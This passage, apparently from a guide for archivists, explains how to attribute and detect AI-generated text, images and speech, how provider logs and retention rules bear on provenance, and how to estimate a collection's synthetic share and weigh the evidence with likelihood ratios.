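Delta always identifies a closest candidate, even if the real author isn't among the candidates. The archivist should therefore add the nephew's emails and some chatbot letters that imitate the uncle to the comparison. A 2025 study that Desai and colleagues cite found that models such as GPT-4o struggled to imitate ordinary writers from a few samples. Newer models may well do better, and the nephew supplied twenty samples.

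Naming authors also seriously threatens anonymity. Through their APIs, Fable and Opus refused on fewer than 2% of documents. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, and rewording with AI gives only partial protection, lowering Opus's accuracy on Reddit comments from 16.8% to 10.4%. An investigator who wants to know whether a leaked memo is machine-written should ask only that. A prompt that asks for the author may return the whistleblower's name, and it will also put the memo on an AI company's servers.

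### Why probabilities would identify a model and words seldom do

A language model computes far more information than appears in its text. At each step it produces an internal state h, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary: s = Wh. With 100,000 tokens, s has 100,000 entries, but only 4,000 of them can vary independently. The possible score lists therefore lie in a 4,000-dimensional subspace that depends on the model's W. Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta showed in 2024 that this subspace can serve as a model's signature. Someone with enough complete score lists could recognise the model without knowing its parameters.

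The signature in a model's word probabilities is lost when the model picks a word. Suppose one model gives "grey" a probability of 0.52 and "overcast" 0.31, while another gives them 0.47 and 0.40. If both pick "grey", they print the same word, and the scores for the other 99,999 words are lost. A letter pasted into an email contains only the chosen words.

The wording of a text still carries some statistical evidence of its source. If the true source gives each word of a letter, on average, a probability 2% higher than a rival model does, then a 500-word letter is about 20,000 times as probable under the true source (1.02^500). But the investigator needs both models to compute this, which usually means they must be open-weight. She also needs the prompt, because the same model gives the same text very different probabilities under different prompts. Usually she has neither the prompt nor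 the settings, and the error from guessing them can easily exceed 2% a word. If a company's customer saved the probabilities with the output, as some programming interfaces allow, that file is much better evidence than the text and worth asking for.

### Traces in images

Image generators leave traces because they build each picture with the same process. Most enlarge a small internal code into a full-size image, which can leave faint regular patterns. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025), a review, describes the classic way to use these patterns, which resembles the test for camera noise. The examiner estimates a pattern for each known generator, correlates the disputed picture's noise with each one, and picks the generator with the highest correlation. This method separated older generators cleanly. However, *Boon or Bane* (2026) found that the noise in AI images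 is not predominantly additive, meaning that it isn't simply a fixed pattern laid over each picture. Averaging many pictures may therefore capture less of a generator's trace than of a camera's.

A newer approach tests the candidate models directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DNA*, extend the reconstruction test, which uses a generator's encoder and decoder (together called an autoencoder). They add a test of the backbone, the part that creates a picture's compact code. Variants of one model often share an autoencoder and differ in the backbone, so the method works in two stages:

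1. Run the picture through each family's autoencoder twice and compare the two errors. A picture from that family should already fit, while a foreign one changes noticeably on the first pass. The method adjusts for how plain the picture is. If no family fits, the source is unknown.
2. Within the chosen family, add noise to the picture's code at several levels and have each model predict how to remove it. The true source should make the smallest errors.

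The method was right 89.11% of the time on a benchmark of 30,000 images, which covered 24 candidate models in six families and included some images from outside them. It needs no trained classifier but, like other reconstruction tests, is mainly suited to open-weight models. Its second stage also assumes that the variant that made the image is among the candidates. If someone used a private adaptation of a public model, the method may attribute the image to another variant of that model.

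For closed models, examiners have to rely on samples. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) matches a picture against a register of generators. With one sample image from each generator, its method reached a mean average precision of 53.3%, where 100% would mean the right matches always ranked first.

### Removing and forging an image's traces

*Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) is the first systematic security test of such traces. It covers 14 attribution methods, 12 image generators and five kinds of attack, some meant to erase the trace and others to plant another generator's. Attackers who knew the method's inner workings often removed the trace more than 80% of the time, and those with limited access succeeded more than half the time. Forgery was harder, and its success varied with the generator the attacker wanted to blame. No method was both accurate and robust against every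 kind of attacker. In the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack, study finds*, Yao adds that simple everyday edits could also "smudge" the evidence.

If a trace has been removed, the examiner can't name a source and should say so. A forged trace could make an innocent company or its customers look responsible, so even a modest forgery rate is worrying when the finding supports an accusation. *SPRINT* (2025) tries to hinder attackers by keeping secret which pixels its test reconstructs. That may work for a platform's internal checks, but it is a poor fit for a trial, where the other side's expert will want to know exactly what the test measured.

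### Traces in synthetic speech

Speech generators leave traces too, including some that listeners can't hear. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptible or Not?*, made 25,000 clips with ten generators and trained three classifiers to identify which generator made a clip, a task where chance accuracy is 10%. The best classifier was 99.7% accurate on clips like its training data and 85.7% accurate on clips from a different collection of speakers and scripts. Between the same two tests, the accuracy of the other two fell from 95% to 64% and from 73% to 52%.

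Li and colleagues then added a little noise to the clips and rounded the sound to 10 bits, which leaves 1,024 possible levels. Most of the 20 listeners couldn't hear a difference, but the best classifier's accuracy fell by 48 points. By contrast, changing a voice from neutral to happy, sad or angry lowered accuracy by at most 4 points on familiar material, though one generator's angry voice lowered it by 18 points on the unfamiliar collection. The useful traces therefore seem to lie mostly in inaudible detail. Such detail may persist when a company improves how its voices sound, but a trivial change to the file can destroy it.

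An item may also come from a generator that is not on the list. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume access to every possible generator, and describes how an examiner can instead compare a clip with reference clips to judge whether they share a source. For example, investigators could link three fraudulent phone calls to each other without knowing which program made the voice. Tools that do name a generator can at least learn to reject clips from unknown ones. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) reports 99.76% accuracy on known speech systems. At a threshold that accepted 95% of clips from known systems, its tool also accepted 2.04% of clips from unknown ones. The rounding experiment gives reason to doubt that these figures would hold if the file had been handled carelessly.

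### Searching a company's stored outputs

An AI company could avoid most of these difficulties by looking up the item in its own records. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues first proposed this for text in 2023, as a defence against rewording. It works as follows:

1. The company stores each text its model produces, with a numerical code that represents its meaning.
2. Someone submits a disputed text, and the system computes the same kind of code for it.
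3. The system finds the stored text with the most similar code.
4. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the company reports a match.

One method compares a text with stored AI outputs, using codes that represent each text's meaning. Rewording usually keeps the meaning, so the codes stay close. In a test with 15 million stored texts, the method found 80% to 97% of reworded outputs while wrongly matching 1% of human texts. A match could also identify the model, the time and the account, if the stored record includes them.

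A match with a chatbot's stored output doesn't prove that the chatbot wrote the text. If a woman pastes in her own essay and asks the chatbot to correct the commas, the stored output will be almost identical to her essay, so the investigator needs to see the request as well as the reply. Unless the company kept every output, the lack of a match is only weak evidence that its model didn't produce the text, and it is no evidence about other companies' models.

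The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* suggests an optional scheme in which search engines could index the outputs of free chatbots. The records would include the replies and the date but not the users' requests, and software would remove personal details. The proposal acknowledges that the replies might still reveal who the user was. It also notes that rival companies could train models on the published outputs, which would encourage distillation, a practice that already makes attribution harder.

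### Registers of images

Adobe already runs a register of this kind for images. Collomosse and Parsons (2024) report in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* that Adobe computes a perceptual hash, a code that stays similar when a picture is slightly altered, for many millions of images from its Firefly generator each day. It uses these hashes to recover signed metadata that a platform has stripped. Adobe trained a neural network to give nearly the same code to a resized or recompressed copy and a different code to a picture whose content has changed. A search finds the closest stored codes, and a second network compares each candidate with the picture being checked to remove false matches.

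The search is deliberately sensitive to editing so that an altered picture doesn't inherit the original's record, but this means a forger who repaints part of a Firefly image may escape it. Collomosse and Parsons don't think such lookups are practical for every picture on the web, because a browser would have to send a query for each image without metadata, which would raise costs and reveal what people look at. Young and colleagues at Microsoft also reject perceptual hashing as a way to get high-confidence results, but consider it valuable for manual investigations in high-risk cases. They suggest that companies give forensic investigators access to weaker signals that would confuse the public. That seems right for archives and courts, which can follow up an uncertain match with other evidence.

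The first draft of the EU's code of practice required registers and logs "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The final version made them optional.

### What the public tools cover

The checking tools that companies offer the public look for marks and don't search past outputs. They are still worth trying on a file that seems unmarked, because a watermark can remain after the metadata is gone. OpenAI opened its tool for images in May 2026 and extended it to audio on 31 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The table shows who can check what with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools.

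| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Anyone; signed metadata and watermark | Anyone; signed metadata |
| Audio | Anyone; watermark | No audio watermark listed |
| PDF files | Anyone | Signed metadata on supported file types |
| Text | Approved organisations | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |

Signed metadata, if it survives, can identify the issuer, the model and the time of generation, but a watermark alone may not identify the model or time. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that a "not detected" result doesn't rule out that an OpenAI model, even an older one, made the item. It also tells users not to infer a prompt, account or individual from a result. Audio sent through the API can be at most 60 seconds long, so examiners must check longer recordings in pieces.

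At present, someone with an unidentified picture has to try each company's detection tool in turn. Signatories to the EU code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service. Freshfields lists the groups that must get free access without volume limits, including police, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. The list doesn't name archives, but the ordinary free allowance would probably be enough for a small one.

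### How long the records last

A company willing to search its logs can find only what it has kept, and retention policies vary by company, product and user settings and change over time. In 2025 OpenAI normally removed a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it, and kept most business customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. That year Anthropic began keeping consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and otherwise for 30 days after deletion. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default. An investigator should check the policy that applied on the item's date and contact the company quickly.

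Chats that nobody deletes usually stay in the user's account much longer than OpenAI keeps its internal logs, so the uncle's ChatGPT history is a better place to look for the origin of the letter about pumps. If the history still exists and his heirs can lawfully obtain an export, the archivist may find his request, the draft and the date. These would show whether the opinions about the pumps were his.

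### The 2025 preservation order

A copyright case briefly suspended these deletion periods. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training on their articles and reproducing them, and they wanted the chatbot's outputs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to remove. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users outside the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

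The order covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid plans and most use through the programming interface. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu versions and customers whose contracts ruled out storage. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI kept some of the data it had already saved. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

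A text generated and deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore survive when one from the spring of 2024 doesn't. Its survival doesn't make it available to archivists, because OpenAI held the data for the lawsuit under restricted access. A court can stop future deletion but can't restore what a company has already erased, so a litigant who may need a chatbot's logs should ask for their preservation at the start of the case.

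### Privacy against later traceability

Keeping every output for decades would make many questions about origin much easier to answer. It would also create a record of people's illnesses, debts, quarrels and legal problems that thieves, governments and opposing lawyers could get hold of. People might stop asking a chatbot about a suspicious lump if they knew the answer would be stored for decades. Most of those chats will never matter to an investigation, so storing full conversations indefinitely seems to do more harm than good.

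A company could store less than the full text, for example only a secretly keyed hash of every run of eight consecutive words. A 500-word letter contains 493 such runs. If the user changes ten widely spaced words, at most 80 runs change, and the other 413 (84%) still match. The company could then confirm that its model had produced most of the letter, but it could not name the user unless it had also stored the account. The check would fail if the letter were thoroughly reworded.

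This compromise has drawbacks. Anyone with access to the key could test whether the model had ever produced a particular sentence, which might reveal something about a person if nobody else was likely to have asked for it. A match would also not show whether the user wrote the words first and only asked for corrections. Investigators of serious crimes would want to know which account was used, and a court can order the company to disclose it if the company has it. Perhaps it is best to keep hashes for years and identities for months, though a forged will may not surface until long after the identities have been deleted.

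### Models without a central log

None of these arrangements covers an open-weight model that someone runs at home, since no company logs the request. If a firm hosts an open-weight model for customers, it may have logs, but the text doesn't identify the firm. The hardest case may be a letter that somebody generates at home with Kimi K3. Its style suggests that Claude wrote it, but neither Anthropic nor Moonshot has a record of it.

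Anyone can still run an old version of an open-weight model years later, so investigators can test an image against it. The company behind a closed model may have a log, but outsiders can't run the model themselves.

For a model run at home, the remaining records are on the user's machine. A disk image may contain the model file, the chat program's history, saved prompts or earlier versions of the picture. If the archivist could examine the nephew's laptop and found an image generator that he installed in May 2026, that would show only that he had the means to make the flood photograph. A saved prompt for a picture of the market square under a metre of water would be much stronger evidence that he made it.

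## Estimating the synthetic share of a collection

An archivist who can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a particular letter may still be able to estimate how many of ten thousand letters chatbots wrote. A detector's mistakes on individual letters are unpredictable, but they occur at a fairly steady rate over many letters, so she can measure that rate and correct for it. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect blood test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual correction in 1978.

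### The correction

The items that a detector flags include synthetic ones that it has caught and genuine ones that it has flagged by mistake. If f is the flagged share of a collection, then

f = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the prevalence, the true share of synthetic items, gives

prevalence = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

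Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 1,200 of 10,000 letters, or 12%. If its specificity is 0.97, the synthetic share is 0.09 / 0.77, or 11.7%, and about 265 of the flagged letters are genuine. If its specificity is 0.90, the share is 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9%, and about 971 of the flagged letters are genuine. The flags look the same in both cases, so the archivist needs to know how often the detector wrongly flags letters like these.

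Sensitivity matters less than specificity in this example. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimate would rise from 11.7% to 13.4%. In a mostly synthetic collection, sensitivity matters more. If the detector flagged 60% of the letters, lowering the specificity from 0.97 to 0.90 would move the estimate only from 74% to 71%, but lowering the sensitivity to 0.70 would move it to 85%. The formula gives a negative number when the detector flags a smaller share of items than its false positive rate. That usually means the synthetic share is too small for this detector to measure, or the false positive rate comes from the wrong kind of text.

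Researchers who don't know the sensitivity sometimes set it to 1. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a study of scientific preprints, does this after measuring the false positive rate on papers from 2020 to 2022. For the letters, this would give 0.09 / 0.97, or 9.3%. That is a reasonable minimum, since any lower sensitivity would give a higher estimate.

### Five million web pages

The estimate that about a quarter of crawlable web pages contain AI-written text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which Adam Visokay, Soumyakanti Pan and colleagues wrote in 2026. They proceeded as follows:

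1. They took 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 and kept the pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. That left 58% of the captures.
2. In each snapshot they ranked sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to a site, and divided them into six tiers. They took the top tier of about 900 sites whole, because a simple random sample would have contained few of them, and drew sites at random from the other tiers. They then drew random pages from each site, for a total of 5,118,347 pages.
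3. They ran the free version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page with English text. The two tools work differently, so their mistakes should rarely coincide. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both tools flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 that chance would predict.
4. They treated flags in the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as false positives, because very few people published AI-written pages then.
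5. They measured sensitivity on collections of known AI text and left out those on which a detector had been trained. Keeping them would have made the free Pangram look better than it is and lowered the estimated prevalence by roughly 20%.
6. A statistical model estimated the prevalence and the error rates together for each combination of language, length, site tier and domain ending. It then weighted each combination by the number of such pages in the snapshot.

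The estimated synthetic share for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The fourth step changed the error rates greatly. The researchers had set the threshold of the free Pangram detector so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a test collection. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Anyone who relied on the 1% figure would have counted many old pages as AI-written.

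The share varies widely between kinds of page:

| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Top tier of sites | 11.6% |
| Bottom tier of sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The top tier includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and the bottom tier includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for nearly 79% of the growth since December 2021. Some of the gap between domain endings reflects other differences, such as language. If .com and .gov pages had the same mix of languages, lengths and tiers, the gap between them would shrink from 23.6 to 18.9 points. The figure for pages with no English is the least reliable, because only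 one detector scored them, and it misses most AI text in other languages.

The narrow interval around 23.6% depends on the assumption that the detectors' error rates shifted once after 2021 and then stayed fixed. When Visokay and colleagues allowed no shift, the estimate rose to 27.7%, but this version fitted the data much worse. When they let specificity drift from one snapshot to the next in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. The data could not separate these explanations, because a rise in flags can come from more AI text or from a detector that has begun to misjudge human text. For the same reason, a 12% flag rate can mean a synthetic share of 11.7% or 2.9%.

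Binoculars might have helped to tell the two apart, but according to the model it was barely better than chance on web pages, even though it had caught between 34% and 73% of AI texts in the test collections. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Pangram flagged. The estimate therefore depends mostly on one detector. It is good evidence that AI text has spread quickly and is more common on obscure sites than on central ones, but the true total could lie well outside the published interval.

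### Why other estimates range from 9% to 89%

Other researchers have estimated the synthetic share of different collections. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled English web pages for the Pew Research Center. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages newly saved by the Wayback Machine. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* covers newspaper articles. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, examined scientific papers.

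| Study | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the archive | First half of 2025 | 35% |
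| *AI use in American newspapers* | New articles in US newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9.1% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers with AI help in any part | December 2025 | 89% |

Pew's figure of 10% is far below the 32.8% found for English pages a month later, although both teams used the free Pangram. Uncorrected errors explain little of the gap. Pew reports that the tool flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Even if it missed a quarter of the AI pages, the correction would raise 10% only to about 12%. The choice of pages matters more, because Pew's random sample was not limited to pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures if the main text were not extracted. They write that this range brackets Pew's figure, but 10% lies below it, so part of the gap remains unexplained.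 The teams also used different thresholds, which may account for some of it. In both datasets, .com pages had the highest AI share and .edu and .gov pages the lowest.

New pages have a higher synthetic share than the web as a whole, much of which is older than chatbots. Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages by the date the archive first captured them, kept each page's longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words, and ran it through a commercial version of Pangram. Their 35% matches Pew's 35% for dated pages, but theirs covers pages first captured in a given month of 2025, while Pew's covers all pages dated since November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's sample had a publication date in their code, and those pages are not typical of the web. A first capture can also come years after publication, which would lower the share that Dolezal and colleagues found. Neither team corrected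 for detector errors, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The newspaper study found AI text in 9.1% of 186,507 articles. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. False alarms hardly affect these figures, because the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. It flagged 8% of English articles and 31% of those in other languages, the reverse of the pattern on the web. Most of the non-English articles were in Spanish, and small bilingual newsrooms may automate more of their work. An archive should therefore not assume that a pattern from the wider web holds for its own collection.

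The same study shows that two detectors can disagree about individual articles and still nearly agree about the synthetic share. GPTZero passed 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had flagged, and flagged eight of 500 that Pangram had passed. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of it, against Pangram's 9.1%. The two tools would disagree about more than 6,000 articles, but many of the disagreements would cancel out in the total.

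### Counting words in scientific papers

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the share of AI-assisted papers without judging any single paper. They used 1,194,287 open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 and worked as follows:

1. They started with 379 words that had become noticeably more common in 2024 and that suit any subject, such as "delves", "potential" and "these".
2. For each word they measured q, the share of papers that contain it at least once.
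3. They fitted a straight line to the years 2018 to 2022 and extended it, to estimate p, the share that would contain the word if nobody used AI.
4. They calculated (q − p) / (1 − p), which is the smallest share of AI-assisted papers that could explain the excess.

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. At least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts must therefore have had AI help. This calculation is the correction formula with the sensitivity set to 1, treating the presence of "these" as a very crude detector with a false positive rate of 33%.

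A single word gives a minimum well below the true share, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. The researchers therefore counted papers with at least one word from a group, tried groups of different sizes, and kept the one that gave the highest minimum without too much statistical noise. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one word from a large enough group, so they treated the minimum as an estimate of the true share. In simulated collections, the method came within two percentage points of the true share. For December 2025, it estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers were AI-assisted.

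The 89% is high partly because a paper counts if AI helped with any part of it, so it does not mean that machines wrote 89% of biomedical papers. In passages of about 255 words, the share was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections. Authors also use AI to correct their English, and the share for 2025 was 85% in South Korea and 28% in the UK. In a publisher's mid-2025 survey, over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing, which supports a high figure.

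The estimate depends on the straight line used to predict how often people would use a word without AI. If people without AI now used "these" in 36% of abstracts, perhaps because they had read so much chatbot prose, the minimum AI share estimated from that word would fall from 25% to 22%. Other people may avoid words that make them look like a chatbot, which would make the estimate too low. The method also can't show whether a particular paper used AI, since a third of abstracts would contain "these" anyway.

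### When human writing changes

All these corrections take their false positive rates from writing that predates chatbots, so the rates may be too low for people who write today. In the example of 10,000 letters, raising the false positive rate from 3% to 5% would cut the estimate from 11.7% to 9.3%.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) offers some evidence of such a change. Several detectors gave higher AI scores to human academic texts collected after chatbots became common than to earlier ones. One of them, built on the language model RoBERTa, wrongly flagged 92.7% of the earlier texts and 96.4% of the later ones. Because it flags nearly everything, its results are weak evidence of how much the change has affected good detectors. Some of the later authors may also have used AI without saying so.

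*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) compares human scientific writing from before 2022 with later writing that a detector confidently judged to be human, and finds that subjects changed more than style did. The comparison may understate the change in style, because the detector would probably have excluded writing by people who had begun to write like chatbots. Even so, the change in subjects means that a detector trained only on older writing may treat new subjects as a sign of AI and overstate the growth of AI text.

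### An archive's own estimate

Suppose the council gives the town archive 18,000 letters and emails that residents sent between 2023 and 2026, and the archive already holds similar letters from before 2022. The archivist could estimate the share that chatbots wrote as follows:

1. She defines what to count, for example letters in which a chatbot chose most of the words. She leaves out letters under 100 words and notes how many there were.
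2. She draws 1,500 letters at random from the whole register, because the first few boxes may come from one year or one office. She counts a campaign's form letter once, since a detector that misjudges one copy will misjudge them all.
3. She runs the detector on 1,000 letters that the council registered before 2022. It flags 30, so the specificity is 0.97.
4. She asks several chatbots, old and new, to write 400 letters on the subjects of real ones. The detector flags 320 of these, so the sensitivity is 0.80.
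5. She runs the same version of the detector, with the same threshold, on the 1,500 recent letters. It flags 180, or 12%.
6. The formula gives 11.7%. Allowing for chance in all three samples, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 14%.

Across the whole collection, that is between about 1,650 and 2,550 letters. The interval doesn't account for changes in how people write, or for the possibility that residents prompt chatbots differently from the archivist. If some letters are scans with transcription errors, she should measure the specificity separately on old scans.

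She should also check the origin of some letters by looking for drafts or asking the senders, because reading a letter closely won't settle who wrote it. About 40 of the 180 flagged letters should be genuine, so if she settles the origin of 60 flagged letters, she should find about 13 genuine ones. If she finds 30, the detector is doing worse on recent letters than on old ones, and the estimate is too high. Checking unflagged letters is less productive, since only about 35 of the 1,320 should be synthetic, and 60 checks would probably turn up one or two.

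The lack of an AI disclosure is weak evidence that a flag was wrong. The newspaper researchers manually checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use.

### Label, separate or keep

Most archives would probably do best to keep all the letters in place and record the estimate in the collection's description, with its uncertainty interval, the date, and the detector's version and threshold. The council received and answered these letters whether or not AI wrote them, and moving the flagged ones would break their links to the replies.

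Labelling individual letters is riskier than estimating the overall share. Run on all 18,000 letters, the detector would flag about 2,160, of which roughly 480 would be genuine. Labelling those 480 would attach a false statement to residents' letters, perhaps permanently. An archive can instead store the scores, described as scores, where staff and researchers can consult them, and keep "AI-generated" out of the public catalogue. If the true specificity were 0.90, four flags in five would be wrong and even the stored scores would be of little use.

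Separating out the flagged letters makes more sense in a copy made for a particular purpose. A linguist studying how residents write could use a copy without them. About 2.7% of its letters would be synthetic, compared with 11.7% in the full set, and the linguist would lose 3% of the genuine ones. A historian counting complaints about the pumps should use the full set, because the count doesn't depend on who chose the words.

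The 11.7% estimate applies only to the letters the archivist sampled. She can't apply it to the uncle's hard disk, which holds one man's letters and possibly his nephew's forgeries. She also can't use it to decide whether the resident who sent a particular letter in 2024 wrote it.

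## Weighing the evidence and recording the finding

The share of a collection that is synthetic gives the archivist a starting probability that any one item in it is synthetic. Each further piece of evidence raises or lowers that probability by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the item is synthetic divided by its probability if the item is genuine. A ratio below one points towards a genuine item.

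### An invented example: one flagged photograph

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

Suppose a local photographer offers the town archive a picture of a storm in 2025, and about 5% of the pictures people offer the archive are synthetic. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01 flags the picture as synthetic. A flag is 90 times as probable for a synthetic picture as for a genuine one (0.90 / 0.01), so the odds that this one is synthetic rise from 0.053 to 4.7, and the probability from 5% to 83%.

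The archivist then notices that the archive's upload form re-encoded the file before the detector saw it. On re-encoded pictures, the detector's sensitivity is 0.50 and its false positive rate is 0.10. The flag is now five times as probable for a synthetic picture as for a real one, and the probability that the picture is synthetic is 21%.

She also has evidence from the deposit. The photographer came in person, signed a statement and showed her the rest of the day's pictures. If 60% of genuine pictures arrive with documentation this good and 3% of synthetic ones do, such documentation is twenty times as likely for a genuine picture, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/20 for synthetic origin.

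| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the picture is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 5% |
| Flag on the original file | 90 | 83% |
| Flag on a re-encoded file | 5 | 21% |
| Flag on the original file, documented deposit | 90 / 20 = 4.5 | 19% |
| Flag on a re-encoded file, documented deposit | 5 / 20 = 0.25 | 1.3% |

A probability of 19% is still almost four times the starting figure, so if the flag came from the original file, she has reason to ask for the camera but not to accuse anybody. If the file had been re-encoded, she could reasonably stop there.

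Many tools report a score such as "98% AI" instead of a flag. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, notes that the number might be a transformed model score, a rank within some reference collection or the share of sentences that look machine-written. None of these is the probability that a machine made the item. To turn a score into a likelihood ratio, the archivist can run the tool on similar items of known origin and compare how often synthetic and genuine ones score about that high. This calibration may not carry over to new generators. According to *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), people already use detector scores as degrees of trust, but researchers have seldom studied that problem.

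### Two claims at a time

A likelihood ratio compares only two claims, so a large ratio can mislead if the dispute is about a different claim. Forensic voice examiners, for example, report how much more probable their findings are if a suspect is the speaker than if someone else is. A good clone of the suspect's voice will also produce a large ratio.

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested this with two of the three examiners who routinely did such work in the Czech Republic. One examiner processed 20 Czech recordings with the usual tools, knowing that some might be synthetic. The four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of the four full clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, received 32.7 and 14.9, and the examiner suspected neither. One of these two clones had an average pitch of about 114 Hz, compared with 88 Hz in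 the reference recording. Four speakers and one examiner are too few to show how often this happens, but the results show that strong evidence of whose voice is on a recording can be no evidence of where the recording came from.

The archivist should therefore write down both claims before calculating anything. For the flood photograph, they might be "the uncle took it in the square in June 2016" and "someone generated it in 2026". Both could be false, since the picture might be a real photograph of another town.

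### Where the starting figure comes from

The starting probability, or prior, often matters as much as the detector. Schnell describes a detector that classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human essays correctly. Where 1% of essays are AI-generated, a flagged essay has about a 16% chance of being one of them. Where half are, the chance is 95%. The storm picture is just as sensitive:

| Prior | After the flag | After the flag and the documented deposit |
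|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 4% |
| 5% | 83% | 19% |
| 20% | 96% | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 82% |

The prior is also often the least reliable number in the calculation. Developers can measure a detector's errors on thousands of items, but nobody has measured how many storm pictures offered to one small archive are synthetic. An estimate for a whole collection applies to an item drawn at random, but archivists mostly examine items that somebody already doubts. It is also unclear which collection to use, because the flood photograph is a family picture, a picture of a disaster and a picture from a man with an image generator on his laptop, and each description suggests a different prior.

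The archivist can also easily count the same evidence twice, for example by raising her prior because the sky looks too smooth and then adding the result of a detector that reacts to the same smoothness. It is safest to fix the prior before seeing any results, and to show the answer for a low and a high prior as well. If the conclusion changes between them, the evidence isn't strong enough to support it.

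Forensic experts leave the prior to the court. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, tells them to report how much more probable their observations are under one claim than under the other. The judge or jury then decides which claim is true, based on all the evidence. An archivist has no judge or jury, so she has to choose a prior herself. If she records it separately from the likelihood ratios, a later reader who disagrees with it can easily replace it and redo the calculation.

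### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among items of the same origin, one result doesn't help predict the other. The detector's flag and the photographer's paperwork are probably independent, but the results of two detectors often aren't.

The free and commercial Pangram detectors often miss the same AI texts, so their verdicts are not independent. On one collection of AI texts in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the free version missed 28%. The commercial version missed 36% of the texts the free version missed and 4% of those it caught, or about 13% overall. Both tools therefore missed about 10% of the AI texts, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives only 3.6%. If both tools pass nearly all human writing of the kind in question, a double verdict of "human" is about ten times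 as probable for a human text as for an AI text. Multiplying the miss rates would put that ratio at almost 30.

Their false alarms overlapped much less. The commercial version flagged none of the 1,593 old web pages that the free one had wrongly flagged, so when both flag a text, the second flag adds a lot of evidence. The archivist therefore needs the second test's error rates on items that got the same result from the first test. If she can't find those rates, she should count only the better of the two tests.

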